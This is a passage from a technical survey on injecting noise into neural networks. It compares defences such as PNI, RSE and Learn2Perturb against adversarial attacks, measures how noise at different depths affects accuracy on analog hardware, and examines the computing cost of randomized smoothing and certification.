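Even without smoothing, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points, which contradicts the plateau that Rakin and colleagues reported for the same architecture. Differences in training or step size may explain the conflict. Adding smoothing lowered accuracy further, to 13.7%. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a larger network with PGD adversarial training and no noise kept 48.3% accuracy under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. The attacks and networks differ, but a gap this wide makes it doubtful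 that PNI adds much to adversarial training, at least on ResNet-18.

The five warning signs can reveal that a defence hides its gradients, but these results also show that a defence with none of the signs can still have a loss surface too rugged for ordinary PGD.

### Why another comparison favours activations

Dziedzic and Krishnan reached the opposite conclusion, that noise works better on activations than on weights. Without adversarial training in either case, RSE was much more robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack than a VGG16 with noise on its weights.

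Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely affected clean accuracy but gave no robustness. Noise of 0.02, added only at test time, reduced accuracy to chance. Training with the noise made it possible to raise the standard deviation to 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

They give two reasons why activation noise works better. A network has about ten times as many activations as weights, and the activations' standard deviation is about ten times as large. The activations can therefore take more noise in total before it overwhelms the signal.

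The two comparisons set the noise strength differently. Dziedzic and Krishnan chose it by hand and used ordinary training, while Rakin and colleagues learned it during adversarial training. When Dziedzic and Krishnan trained RSE the way PNI is trained, the learned noise usually became too weak and the network was much less robust. The same thing may have happened to the activation noise in Rakin and colleagues' comparison. If so, weight noise did better because training left more of it in place, and the result is weak evidence of which location is better when each has its best noise strength.

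The earlier result that RSE with hand-set noise and adversarial training usually beat PNI supports this explanation. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, PNI was only as robust as plain adversarial training at most distortion levels. PNI and the RSE combination were about equally robust to a query-based attack that follows the decision boundary, but randomness in the predicted labels disrupts that attack from the start. Only about 20% of its initial adversarial images were still misclassified when the main search began.

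### Learn2Perturb: keeping the noise from vanishing

Jeddi and colleagues designed Learn2Perturb to keep training from shrinking the noise. It adds noise after every convolution and learns a separate strength for each activation. For the first convolution of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it has 16,384 strengths, while PNI has one.

Training starts with 20 epochs (passes through the training images) without noise. After that it alternates between two steps, using PGD adversarial examples throughout:

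1. Hold the noise strengths fixed and update the weights to reduce the classification loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the strengths $\theta$ to reduce the classification loss plus $\gamma\, g(\theta)$, where
$$g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}$$

The extra term rewards larger strengths in proportion to $\gamma$. Its upward push on each strength $\theta$ is $\gamma/(2\tau\sqrt\theta)$, which is five times as strong at $\theta = 0.01$ as at $\theta = 0.25$. The divisor $\tau$ is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ up to the current epoch, so the push weakens to about a fifth of its initial size after 100 epochs. A fixed minimum also keeps every strength above zero.

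The results under seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | ResNet-20 clean | ResNet-20 PGD | 18-layer clean | 18-layer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.8% | 39.1% | 85.5% | 43.9% |
| PNI on weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 87.2% | 49.4% |
| Learn2Perturb | 83.6% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| Learn2Perturb, strengths follow only $g$ | 81.2% | 50.2% | 82.5% | 53.3% |

In the last row, the classification loss does not affect the noise strengths, so the network cannot learn which activations should get more noise. This lowers ResNet-20's accuracy by only 0.9 points under PGD and 2.5 points on clean inputs. Most of Learn2Perturb's advantage over PNI on ResNet-20 seems to come from keeping the noise strong, and learning where to put it mainly protects clean accuracy.

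Much of the robustness measured for PNI and Learn2Perturb under the Carlini-Wagner attack depends on images that have only just crossed the decision boundary. The attack's confidence setting is the margin by which the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. At a setting of 0, the attack fooled the adversarially trained network every time, while PNI kept 66.9% accuracy and Learn2Perturb 83.6%. At a setting of 5, which pushes images further into the wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.8% for PNI and 34.8% for Learn2Perturb.

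Learn2Perturb kept 53.34% accuracy under PGD averaged over 80 draws, but it did not withstand longer attacks. On a ResNet-18, Eustratiadis and colleagues measured 56.1% with 10 ordinary PGD steps and 20.5% with 100. Smoothing lowered these figures to 47.2% and 18.2%.

### Correlated noise on weights

PNI draws the noise for each weight independently. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the noise on different weights move together. For a layer with $N$ weights, they learn the covariance

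$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and $V$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns. To draw the noise, they add independent noise for each weight to $V$ times a list of $M$ random numbers, each of which shifts many weights at once. Setting $M$ to zero leaves only independent noise, as in PNI. With their choice of $M = 5$, a layer of 2,304 weights needs 13,824 noise parameters, while a full covariance matrix would need about 2.7 million.

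On ResNet-20, with adversarial training and seven-step PGD, they report:

| Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Independent, on weights (PNI) | 82.84% | 46.11% |
| Correlated, on weights | 78.48% | 48.84% |
| Correlated, on layer outputs | 83.41% | 45.47% |
| Correlated, on both | 77.07% | 46.07% |

Correlating the noise on the weights raised accuracy under attack by 2.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, so it doesn't clearly improve the tradeoff. The result was better in a wider network, where correlated noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.34% to 55.76% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

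Zheltonozhskii and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to about 33% as they increased the number of PGD steps. They still conclude that the robustness is real, partly because larger attack budgets break the defence, as they should. Some robustness remains at 33%, but plain adversarial training scored 39.14% under the shorter attack. A fair comparison would test both networks with the longer attack.

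Their transfer test raises a similar doubt. The network with plain adversarial training kept 58.8% accuracy on adversarial images made for another network, compared with 54.6% for PNI and 54.1% for correlated noise. The comparison somewhat favours the plain network, because the images were made for a network with correlated noise, and adversarial images tend to transfer best between similar networks.

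Preble and colleagues studied correlated noise again in 2026, but in only one hidden layer at a time. Their results show a drawback of learning noise strengths against a single attack, as PNI does. With correlated noise at layer 2, raising the variance from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10 from 45% to 55%, but lowered accuracy on images with moderate motion blur from 70% to 64%.

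### Noise on non-essential neurons

Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, vary the noise within each layer. They leave the largest activations alone and disturb the rest, on the theory that clean accuracy depends mostly on the large ones. Each convolutional layer works in three steps:

1. Compress the layer's input with a random matrix and compute a rough, low-precision estimate of every activation.
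2. Use the estimates to pick the largest activations, and compute those exactly.
3. Use the rough estimates in place of all the other activations.

The "noise" is the error in the estimates. Replacing 90% of the activations cuts computation, measured in bit operations, by 82.6%. The random matrix stays fixed after initialisation, so the same image should produce the same error every time. That makes this method quite different from a noise layer that draws new noise each time, although Liu, Gagnon and colleagues describe the noise as randomised.

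They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and report these results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 81.71% | 57.08% | 52.53% | 48.85% |
| RSE | 81.24% | 58.76% | 56.49% | 61.18% |
| 90% of activations replaced | 82.37% | 69.08% | 67.27% | 64.65% |
| 99% of activations replaced | 79.47% | 74.61% | 74.55% | 67.07% |

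These scores probably overstate the robustness. With 99% of the activations replaced, 20 steps of PGD do no more damage than a single step, which suggests the gradients are of little use to the attack. The lead over adversarial training also grows from 22 points at a budget of 8/255 to 48 points at 16/255. RSE scores higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so the AutoAttack column isn't a reliable check on the noisy defences either.

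The selection step could be part of the problem, because a tiny change to the image can move an activation into or out of the exactly computed group and make the output jump. Eustratiadis and colleagues found a rugged loss surface in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence without random noise that also treats the largest activations differently from the rest. Their smoothing attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.0% to 33.1% in ten steps.

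Liu, Gagnon and colleagues also replaced the essential activations. Clean accuracy fell even when they replaced only 20% of them, but accuracy under PGD still rose as they replaced more. They attribute that rise to hidden gradients. Hidden gradients could also explain the results for the non-essential activations, and testing this would require an attack that smooths over the jumps.

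## How much accuracy noise costs at different depths

Noise also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, and how much depends on where the noise enters. Researchers who work on analog chips have measured this most directly, because noise in their hardware is unavoidable. An analog chip represents the numbers in every layer with physical quantities that fluctuate, such as voltages, conductances or light. According to Wang, Borras and colleagues, in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, errors can arise when the chip stores the weights, when it reads them back and during the arithmetic, so each layer adds its own noise.

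### Finding the fragile layers

*Walking Noise* tested one layer at a time:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the output of one layer and leave the rest of the network clean.
2. Raise the standard deviation of the noise and record the accuracy at each strength.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the strength at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to random guessing.
4. Move the noise to the next layer and repeat.

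The noise strength found in step 3 is the layer's midpoint noise level, and layers with a higher level tolerate more noise. For a CIFAR-10 network with 75% clean accuracy, the halfway point between that and the 10% expected from random guessing is 42.5%. The networks tested were small, mainly one with three fully connected layers and the convolutional network LeNet-5. The tested positions included the outputs of steps without weights, such as activation functions and pooling.

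When LeNet-5 was trained on CIFAR-10 with additive noise and batch normalisation, its first and last layers tolerated less noise than those in between. Without batch normalisation, tolerance also rose from the input towards the middle and then fell, but the last two positions were unusually tolerant. *Walking Noise* attributes this exception to the size of the output layer. Noise there affects only ten numbers, and each is a sum over many weights, so training can easily make them large.

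Networks trained without noise showed a less regular pattern. *Walking Noise* calculated how often a chip should repeat each layer, in inverse proportion to the layer's midpoint level, so higher counts roughly indicate more fragile positions. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, the fragile positions were the first and last of eight. With batch normalisation, the fourth of eleven positions was the most fragile, and the first and last were among the most tolerant. In LeNet-5, the fragile positions were mostly in the first half, with or without batch normalisation.

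Lammie (2026), in *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, found that noise harms some layers of GPT-2, a small language model with 12 blocks (numbered 0 to 11), much more than others. He simulated an analog version of one of its 49 weight matrices at a time, with noise equal to 2.3% of the range of the stored weights, and kept the other 48 exact. He measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word.

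| Weight matrix made analog | Mean rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention output, block 0 | 33.1 |
| First feed-forward matrix, blocks 1 and 2 | 14.0 and 11.8 |
| Second feed-forward matrix, block 0 | 12.8 |
| Attention output, block 11 | 7.3 |
| Output layer | 6.4 |
| Attention output, blocks 2 to 10 | Under 0.22 |

The attention output matrix is the most fragile matrix in block 0 but among the most tolerant in the middle blocks, so depth matters even among matrices that do the same job. Lammie suggests that noise in block 0 does so much harm because it passes through every later block and the model has little redundancy at that point to absorb it. The simulation also clipped the largest weights and rounded the numbers entering and leaving each matrix, so the reported figures include more than the effect of random noise.

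A layer where noise barely reduces accuracy may still be a poor place for a defence, because noise that hardly changes the output may also hardly hinder an attack. The best layer for robustness varied with the network and the attack.

### How networks adapt to the noise

Batch normalisation strongly affects how much a network compensates for additive noise by enlarging its weights. *Walking Noise* compared networks with unrestricted weights to networks with weights restricted to between −1 and 1, at noise near the midpoint level. With batch normalisation, LeNet-5's unrestricted weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large as the restricted ones, depending on the layer. Without it, the ratio was 0.6 to 1.7.

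Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1. Even so, some layers with batch normalisation withstood a noise strength of 10 billion with a loss of no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The activations in these layers had split into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. Multiplying zero by a huge random number still gives zero, while any other value almost always becomes huge. The next layer can therefore distinguish the groups even though the exact values are lost, and batch normalisation brings the huge numbers back to a usable size. To check this, *Walking Noise* replaced all the activations in each group with a single value, and accuracy barely changed.

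This adaptation failed in the last two or three positions, where accuracy fell to chance, probably because no batch normalisation follows to help decode the two groups. It also can't protect a network with noise in every layer, because the last layers are noisy too. For LeNet-5 with batch normalisation and noise in every layer, training with the noise raised the midpoint level from 0.20 to 1.95 when the noise was additive, but only from 0.22 to 0.63 when it was multiplicative.

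Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compares deeper networks on CIFAR-10, with equally strong additive noise after every layer:

| Network | Noisy layers | Clean accuracy | Midpoint level, ordinary training | Midpoint level, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 12 | 75% | 0.286 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | 27 | 87.7% | 0.154 | 2.957 |
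| ResNet-18 | 33 | 86.9% | 0.494 | 3.023 |

Of the three networks, ResNet-18 has the most noisy layers but tolerates noise best, so more noisy layers don't necessarily make a network more fragile. Klein attributes ResNet-18's tolerance to its skip connections. After training with noise, the three networks differ much less in tolerance, and VGG-11 overtakes LeNet-5.

### Before or after the activation function

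*Internal noise in deep neural networks* tested fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. Their hidden layers use the sigmoid activation function, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. It trained the networks without noise, then added noise to one hidden layer. Noise of intensity $D$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$, which is 0.14 for $D = 0.01$ and 1.41 for $D = 1$.

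The smallest network had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and a clean accuracy of 94.2%. Additive noise after the sigmoid had almost no effect up to about $D = 0.01$, but accuracy fell to 31.6% at $D = 1$. Multiplicative noise began to reduce accuracy only at about $D = 0.1$, and accuracy was 47.8% at $D = 1$.

Much of this difference comes from the sigmoid's range. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they never receive more multiplicative noise than additive noise at the same $D$, and an output of 0.5 receives half as much. The result therefore doesn't show that multiplicative noise does less harm than additive noise of equal size. In *Walking Noise*, networks trained with noise in every layer tolerated additive noise better than multiplicative noise.

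The depth comparison used networks with three hidden layers in four sizes:

| Neurons in the three hidden layers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 87.6% |
| 20, 20, 20 | 93.8% |
| 30, 30, 30 | 95.3% |
| 350, 250, 200 | 97.5% |

Noise added after the sigmoid reduced accuracy more in earlier layers than in later ones, at every network size. Wider networks lost less accuracy, but their layers ranked in the same order.

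*Internal noise in deep neural networks* attributes the greater loss of accuracy from noise in earlier layers to the weights. When a neuron adds up independent noisy inputs, the variance of the noise is multiplied by the sum of the neuron's squared weights. In the network with 20 neurons per layer, this sum averaged 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8 in the three weight matrices that follow the first hidden layer. Noise in the first hidden layer passes through all three matrices, while noise in the last hidden layer passes through only the third.

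This explanation leaves out the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4, so that each later hidden layer cuts the variance by a factor of at least 16. If the noise stayed independent, noise from the first hidden layer would reach the output with its variance multiplied by at most

$$\frac{13.3}{16}\times\frac{17.0}{16}\times 23.8 \approx 21$$

which is slightly less than the 23.8 for noise in the last hidden layer. Weight size alone therefore can't explain why the first layer was more fragile. A likely reason is that the noise doesn't stay independent. Every neuron in the second hidden layer receives the same 20 noisy numbers, so their errors are related and can add up in the layers that follow.

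Noise added before the sigmoid reduced accuracy less than noise added after it in every layer tested, and the difference was largest for additive noise. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, which helps explain the difference, since additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 before the sigmoid has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 after it. The comparison uses the same noise strength at both entry points, so later layers receive much weaker noise when it enters before the sigmoid.

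In the network with 20 neurons per layer, earlier layers were still the most fragile under multiplicative noise, but additive noise before the sigmoid changed the layers' order of fragility. More of that additive noise gets through when a neuron is on the steep middle part of the sigmoid than when it is on the flat ends, and a neuron's position on the curve varies between layers and images.

### Worst-case noise in VGG-16

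Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, compared layers using worst-case noise instead of random noise. Their method, Adversarial Noise Propagation, perturbs the hidden layers during training and leaves them alone at prediction. It runs each batch of training images through the network several times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and the numbers entering each activation function.
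2. Update the weights to lower the loss.
3. For each chosen layer, save a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. Add the saved steps to their layers on the next run, and repeat.

In one study, researchers trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with different groups of perturbed layers. Robustness was highest when they perturbed only the first four layers, and including deeper layers reduced it. When they perturbed one layer at a time, robustness also declined with depth. They write that the reasons remain unclear. These comparisons used an attack with a single gradient step, which is a weak test.

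The version with four perturbed layers had 91.7% clean accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the undefended network and 83.1% for PGD adversarial training. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for PGD adversarial training. Combining the two methods gave 44.3% accuracy under the attack and 82.0% clean accuracy.

Perturbing early layers reduced clean accuracy more than perturbing late ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on how much the output changes, which multiplies the perturbation by the weights of every later layer. But later layers can shrink a perturbation, and an upper bound doesn't show how large the actual change is.

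The preference for early layers doesn't transfer directly to random noise, because worst-case noise points along the gradient. Random noise of the same length spreads over all $n$ activations in the layer, so its typical first-order effect on the loss is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10 images, the first convolution of VGG-16 has 65,536 activations and the last 2,048. Replacing worst-case noise with random noise therefore reduces the effect by a factor of about 256 in the first convolution but only 45 in the last, which could reverse their order. The high clean accuracy doesn't transfer either, because the network makes its predictions without noise.

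### Why the rankings of layers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the experiments set the noise strength. Lammie scaled the noise to the weights of each matrix. *Walking Noise* and *Internal noise in deep neural networks* compared layers by the absolute strength of the noise, so a layer can look tolerant just because its activations are large. In LeNet-5 with batch normalisation, for example, most positions without weights of their own had nearly the same midpoint level at different depths, because the normalisation had given their signals a similar scale.

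The width of the noisy layer matters as well, because the next layer can average independent noise away. Suppose every neuron in a layer outputs 1 with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2, and a neuron in the next layer takes their average:

| Neurons in the noisy layer | Noise in the average, independent | Noise in the average, shared by all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
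| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The signal is 1 in every case, so averaging a hundred neurons reduces independent noise tenfold without weakening the signal. This works only if the neurons carry overlapping information. If the next layer depends on a value that only one neuron carries, the other 99 can't reduce the noise in that value.

The last column shows why noise shared by a whole layer is more dangerous. A fluctuating supply voltage, for example, can shift many neurons on a chip at once. Semenova, Porte and Brunner (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, found that only such shared noise had a major effect, while independent noise was mostly negligible. That may not hold for narrow trained networks, since independent noise alone reduced accuracy to 31.6% in the network with 20 hidden neurons.

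Averaging can also stop noise from accumulating with depth. In *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) found this for networks in which each neuron takes a plain average of the previous layer, as long as the slope of the activation function stays below 1. Trained networks don't take plain averages, though, and large weights can amplify the noise again.

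Two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how much noise reaches their output. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (Kolesnikov and Semenova, 2025) compares two digit classifiers with test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%. The same shared noise after the convolution produced output variances that differed by orders of magnitude because of the weights that followed. Shared additive noise changes an output by the noise times the sum of that output's weights, so it cancels if positive and negative weights balance. Ordinary training does not specifically balance them, so a ranking of layers from a single trained network may partly reflect chance.

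Training with noise can make a network more tolerant of it. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) trained networks with 20 hidden neurons under several kinds of noise. Training with shared additive noise made them almost immune to it, even at strengths above those used in training. With independent noise of moderate strength ($D = 0.1$), networks became more tolerant and still reached nearly 90% accuracy once the noise was off, about the same as a network trained without noise. Additive noise at $D = 0.5$ did lasting damage, with accuracy rising only from about 35% to 60% when the noise was reduced.

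Removing noise at prediction doesn't always help a network that trained with it. In Klein's experiments with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the noise at prediction matched the noise in training. The accuracy lost to noise at a given layer therefore depends on the noise in training as well as the noise at prediction.

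## The computing cost of averaging over noisy copies

Averaging over many noise draws makes a noisy network's predictions steadier and usually more accurate, but each prediction then takes many runs of the network. The amount of extra computation depends on where the noise enters, because everything before the first noise layer gives the same result on every draw and has to run only once per input.

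### How placement changes the cost

Let $p$ be the share of the network's computation that comes before the first noise layer, and let $N$ be the number of draws. Measured in forward passes (ordinary runs of the whole network), one prediction costs

$$p + N(1-p)$$

With 100 draws, this gives:

| Where the first noise layer sits | Share before it | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| At the input (input-only and per-convolution noise) | 0% | 100 |
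| After an early layer | 2% | 98.02 |
| Halfway through | 50% | 50.5 |
| Near the end | 90% | 10.9 |

Per-convolution noise takes no more computation than input-only noise, apart from generating the extra random numbers, because both require a full pass through the network for each noisy copy. PixelDP adds its noise after the first convolution, so the copies can share that convolution's output. This saves very little, because the first convolution accounts for far less than 1% of the computation in the 28-layer residual network that Lecuyer and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

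Injecting noise late in the network takes much less computation, but sensitivity is hardest to bound there, so a certified design usually needs almost the full amount of computation. Zeng and colleagues' distance-preserving layers ease this conflict with some loss of accuracy. In the extreme case, where noise is added just before a linear final layer, the average score equals the noise-free score, so the designer could skip the draws.

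### Time and energy

Lecuyer and colleagues timed PixelDP on their CIFAR-10 network, using one graphics processor:

| Draws | Time per image | Time per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 s | 10 ms |
| 10 | 0.02 s | 2 ms |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.3 ms |
| 1,000 | 1.23 s | 1.2 ms |

Processing ten noisy copies takes only twice as long as processing one because a graphics processor can work on many copies at once. A single small image leaves most of the chip idle, so extra copies can use the spare capacity. By about 100 copies the chip is full, and the time then grows in proportion to the number of copies.

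Running the noisy copies in parallel saves less energy than time. Ten draws need ten times the arithmetic after the noise layer, whether the chip runs them in parallel or in sequence. An idle chip also uses some power, so total energy rises less than tenfold, but by more than the time does. On a busy server even the time saving disappears, because other users' images would have filled the spare capacity.

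Copies with noisy weights are harder to run in parallel than copies with noisy activations, because each draw of weight noise needs its own set of weights, while copies with noisy activations can share one.

Averaging over noisy copies is especially slow on small devices, which have little spare capacity. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* timed randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies per image. A 110-layer residual network took 9.8 seconds per image on a data-centre processor (an NVIDIA A100) and 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. On a Raspberry Pi 4, even the compact network SqueezeNet took 690.9 seconds (more than eleven minutes).

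Training with noise adds less computation than averaging over noisy copies because it uses one draw per example. PixelDP lengthened each training step from 0.65 to at most 0.66 seconds, an overhead of 1.5%. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps adds seven forward and backward passes to each training step, so the step takes roughly eight times as much computation.

### How many draws are enough

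Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically took about 300 draws and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single draw. A prediction without a certificate needed only about 25 draws and took roughly three times as long as a single draw.

Certification needs more draws because it has to allow for Monte Carlo error, the gap between an average over $N$ draws and the true average. One of the bounds PixelDP uses is Hoeffding's inequality. For $k$ classes and confidence $\eta$, it puts every class's average score within

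$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2k}{1-\eta}}$$

of its true value. With 10 classes and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln 400$, or about 5.99. The margin is then 0.35 with 25 draws and 0.10 with 300. Halving it takes four times as many draws.

Such margins matter a great deal in PixelDP's check because it multiplies the runner-up's highest plausible score by $e^{2\varepsilon}$, or 7.4 at the usual setting of $\varepsilon = 1$. Suppose the top class scores exactly 1 on every draw and the others score 0. With a margin of 0.10, the check compares 0.90 with about 0.92, so even this result narrowly fails at the full design attack size. It would pass with 319 draws. With 25 draws, the check could certify the same image only up to about a fifth of the design size.

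Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because it allows for scores that swing between 0 and 1. PixelDP can also use empirical Bernstein bounds, which depend on how much the scores actually vary and are tighter when they vary little. Small variation also explains why 25 draws can be enough for a plain prediction. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.2 between draws, the average of 25 draws has a typical error of 0.04.

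Randomized smoothing uses far more draws, partly because it usually works at 99.9% confidence and partly because large radii need a probability very close to 1. Take the best case, in which all $N$ draws give the same class. The highest lower bound that this evidence supports is $0.001^{1/N}$, because a class with that probability would win all $N$ draws only 0.1% of the time. The largest certifiable radius is therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/N})$:

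| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on the class probability | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |

Each tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which takes about 110 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Certifying 50,000 images this way would take more than 1,500 hours.

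### Certifying with fewer draws

A designer who accepts a slightly smaller radius can skip most of the draws. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer draws commonly shrinks the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. This roughly matches the table above, where cutting the draws from 100,000 to 10,000 reduces the largest radius by 16%, and cutting them to 1,000 reduces it by 35%. The reduction is smaller for images with closer votes.

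Better statistical methods can give stronger certificates from the same number of noisy copies. A certificate that bounds each rival class separately has to divide its allowance for error among all the classes, which loosens each bound when there are 1,000 of them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a confidence interval that typically divides the allowance as if there were only three to five classes. The experiments use 10,000 noisy copies per image, and the new interval needs no extra forward passes.

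Sampling can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares one such stopping rule with the standard method and with its own, which replaces the noisy forward passes with an approximate calculation. The figures are certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
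|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, network trained with noise | 41.4% | 9.8 s | 45.4% | 123.5 s |
| Early stopping, network trained with noise | 40.9% | 1.2 s | 45.6% | 24.9 s |
| Standard, network trained without noise | 0.8% | 9.8 s | 0.2% | 123.5 s |
| Laplace-bridged, network trained without noise | 81.1% | 0.7 s | 58.2% | 10.8 s |

Early stopping gives almost the same certified accuracy five to eight times faster, and the certificate keeps its usual meaning.

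The Laplace-bridged results are hard to accept as certificates of the same kind as those from standard smoothing. When standard smoothing ran a network trained without noise on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, it certified 0.8% of the images. The approximation certifies 81.1%, so it evidently doesn't describe how such a network behaves under that much noise. It treats the network as linear around the clean image, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in L2 distance. The method's confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation itself. Its speed is therefore not evidence that valid certificates can be produced with so little computation.

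### Moving the cost out of prediction

Park and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the sampling:

1. Run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the original network and record the share of copies assigned to each class.
2. Train the surrogate to predict those shares from the clean image.
3. On a separate set of images, measure how far the surrogate overestimates the top class's share, and choose an offset large enough to cover most of the errors.
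4. For a new image, run the surrogate once, subtract the offset from its top probability, and convert the result into a radius.

On four datasets, the share of images that the method classified correctly and certified at any radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from 10,000 draws. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.26%, compared with 70.88% with 10,000 draws.

The preparation saves more passes than it uses after about 50,000 predictions on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These thresholds equal the numbers of training images, because preparing each training image takes 10,000 passes and each later prediction saves about as many. Sampling methods that adapt the number of draws still averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes per CIFAR-10 image. Park and colleagues put the thresholds against those methods at about 210,000 and 180,000 predictions, but dividing the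 total preparation passes by those averages gives only 85,000 and 69,000.

The main comparison also used a confidence level of 75% for every method, far below the usual 99.9%. The surrogate's guarantee holds for images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. An attacked image isn't drawn this way, so an attacker could look for images on which the surrogate is confidently wrong.

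Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using held-out images so that, on average, an attack can both flip the label and pass the test on at most 5% of future images.

To cover attacked images, they apply smoothing to the test's error rate. A perturbation of size $r$ can raise an error rate measured under Gaussian noise only by a limited amount. In the version that uses one noisy copy per calibration image, the rate on unattacked images must therefore stay below

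$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 but only 0.4% for a radius of 0.5, so the threshold has to become much stricter as the radius grows. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, they report:

| Method | Images certified | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
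| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Cheap test, then full certificate if it fails | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The single pass covers only the certificate. Choosing the label still takes 50 noisy copies, so total computation falls about 39-fold. The combined method certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than standard smoothing because some images pass the single-pass test but fail full certification.

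The guarantee holds on average over images, not for any particular image or class. That may suit a service that receives mostly ordinary images and occasional attacks. It is a poor fit where attackers choose which images to submit, because they can concentrate on those for which the low-compute test fails.

### When averaging hurts

In RSE, clean accuracy levels off at about 10 draws, and sooner if the noise is weaker. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend 10 when running time matters.

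Averaging over more draws can raise accuracy under weak attacks and lower it under strong ones. When the Carlini-Wagner constant $c$ was below 0.4, averaging over 50 draws raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with a single draw. Above $c = 1.0$, where the attack changed images by an average of more than 0.93 in L2 distance, 50 draws did worse than one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong attack causes most noisy copies of the network to misclassify the image, while a single copy still has some chance of being right.

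A majority vote between two classes shows how this works. If each draw independently gives the right label with the probability in the first column, the chance that the vote is right is:

| One draw | 11 draws | 51 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 93% |
| 40% | 25% | 7% |

Voting makes the label that is already ahead win more often. Weak attacks leave most images in the first row and strong attacks push many into the second, so voting raises overall accuracy under weak attacks and lowers it under strong ones. RSE averages class probabilities instead of counting votes, but the result is much the same when each draw gives one class most of the probability.

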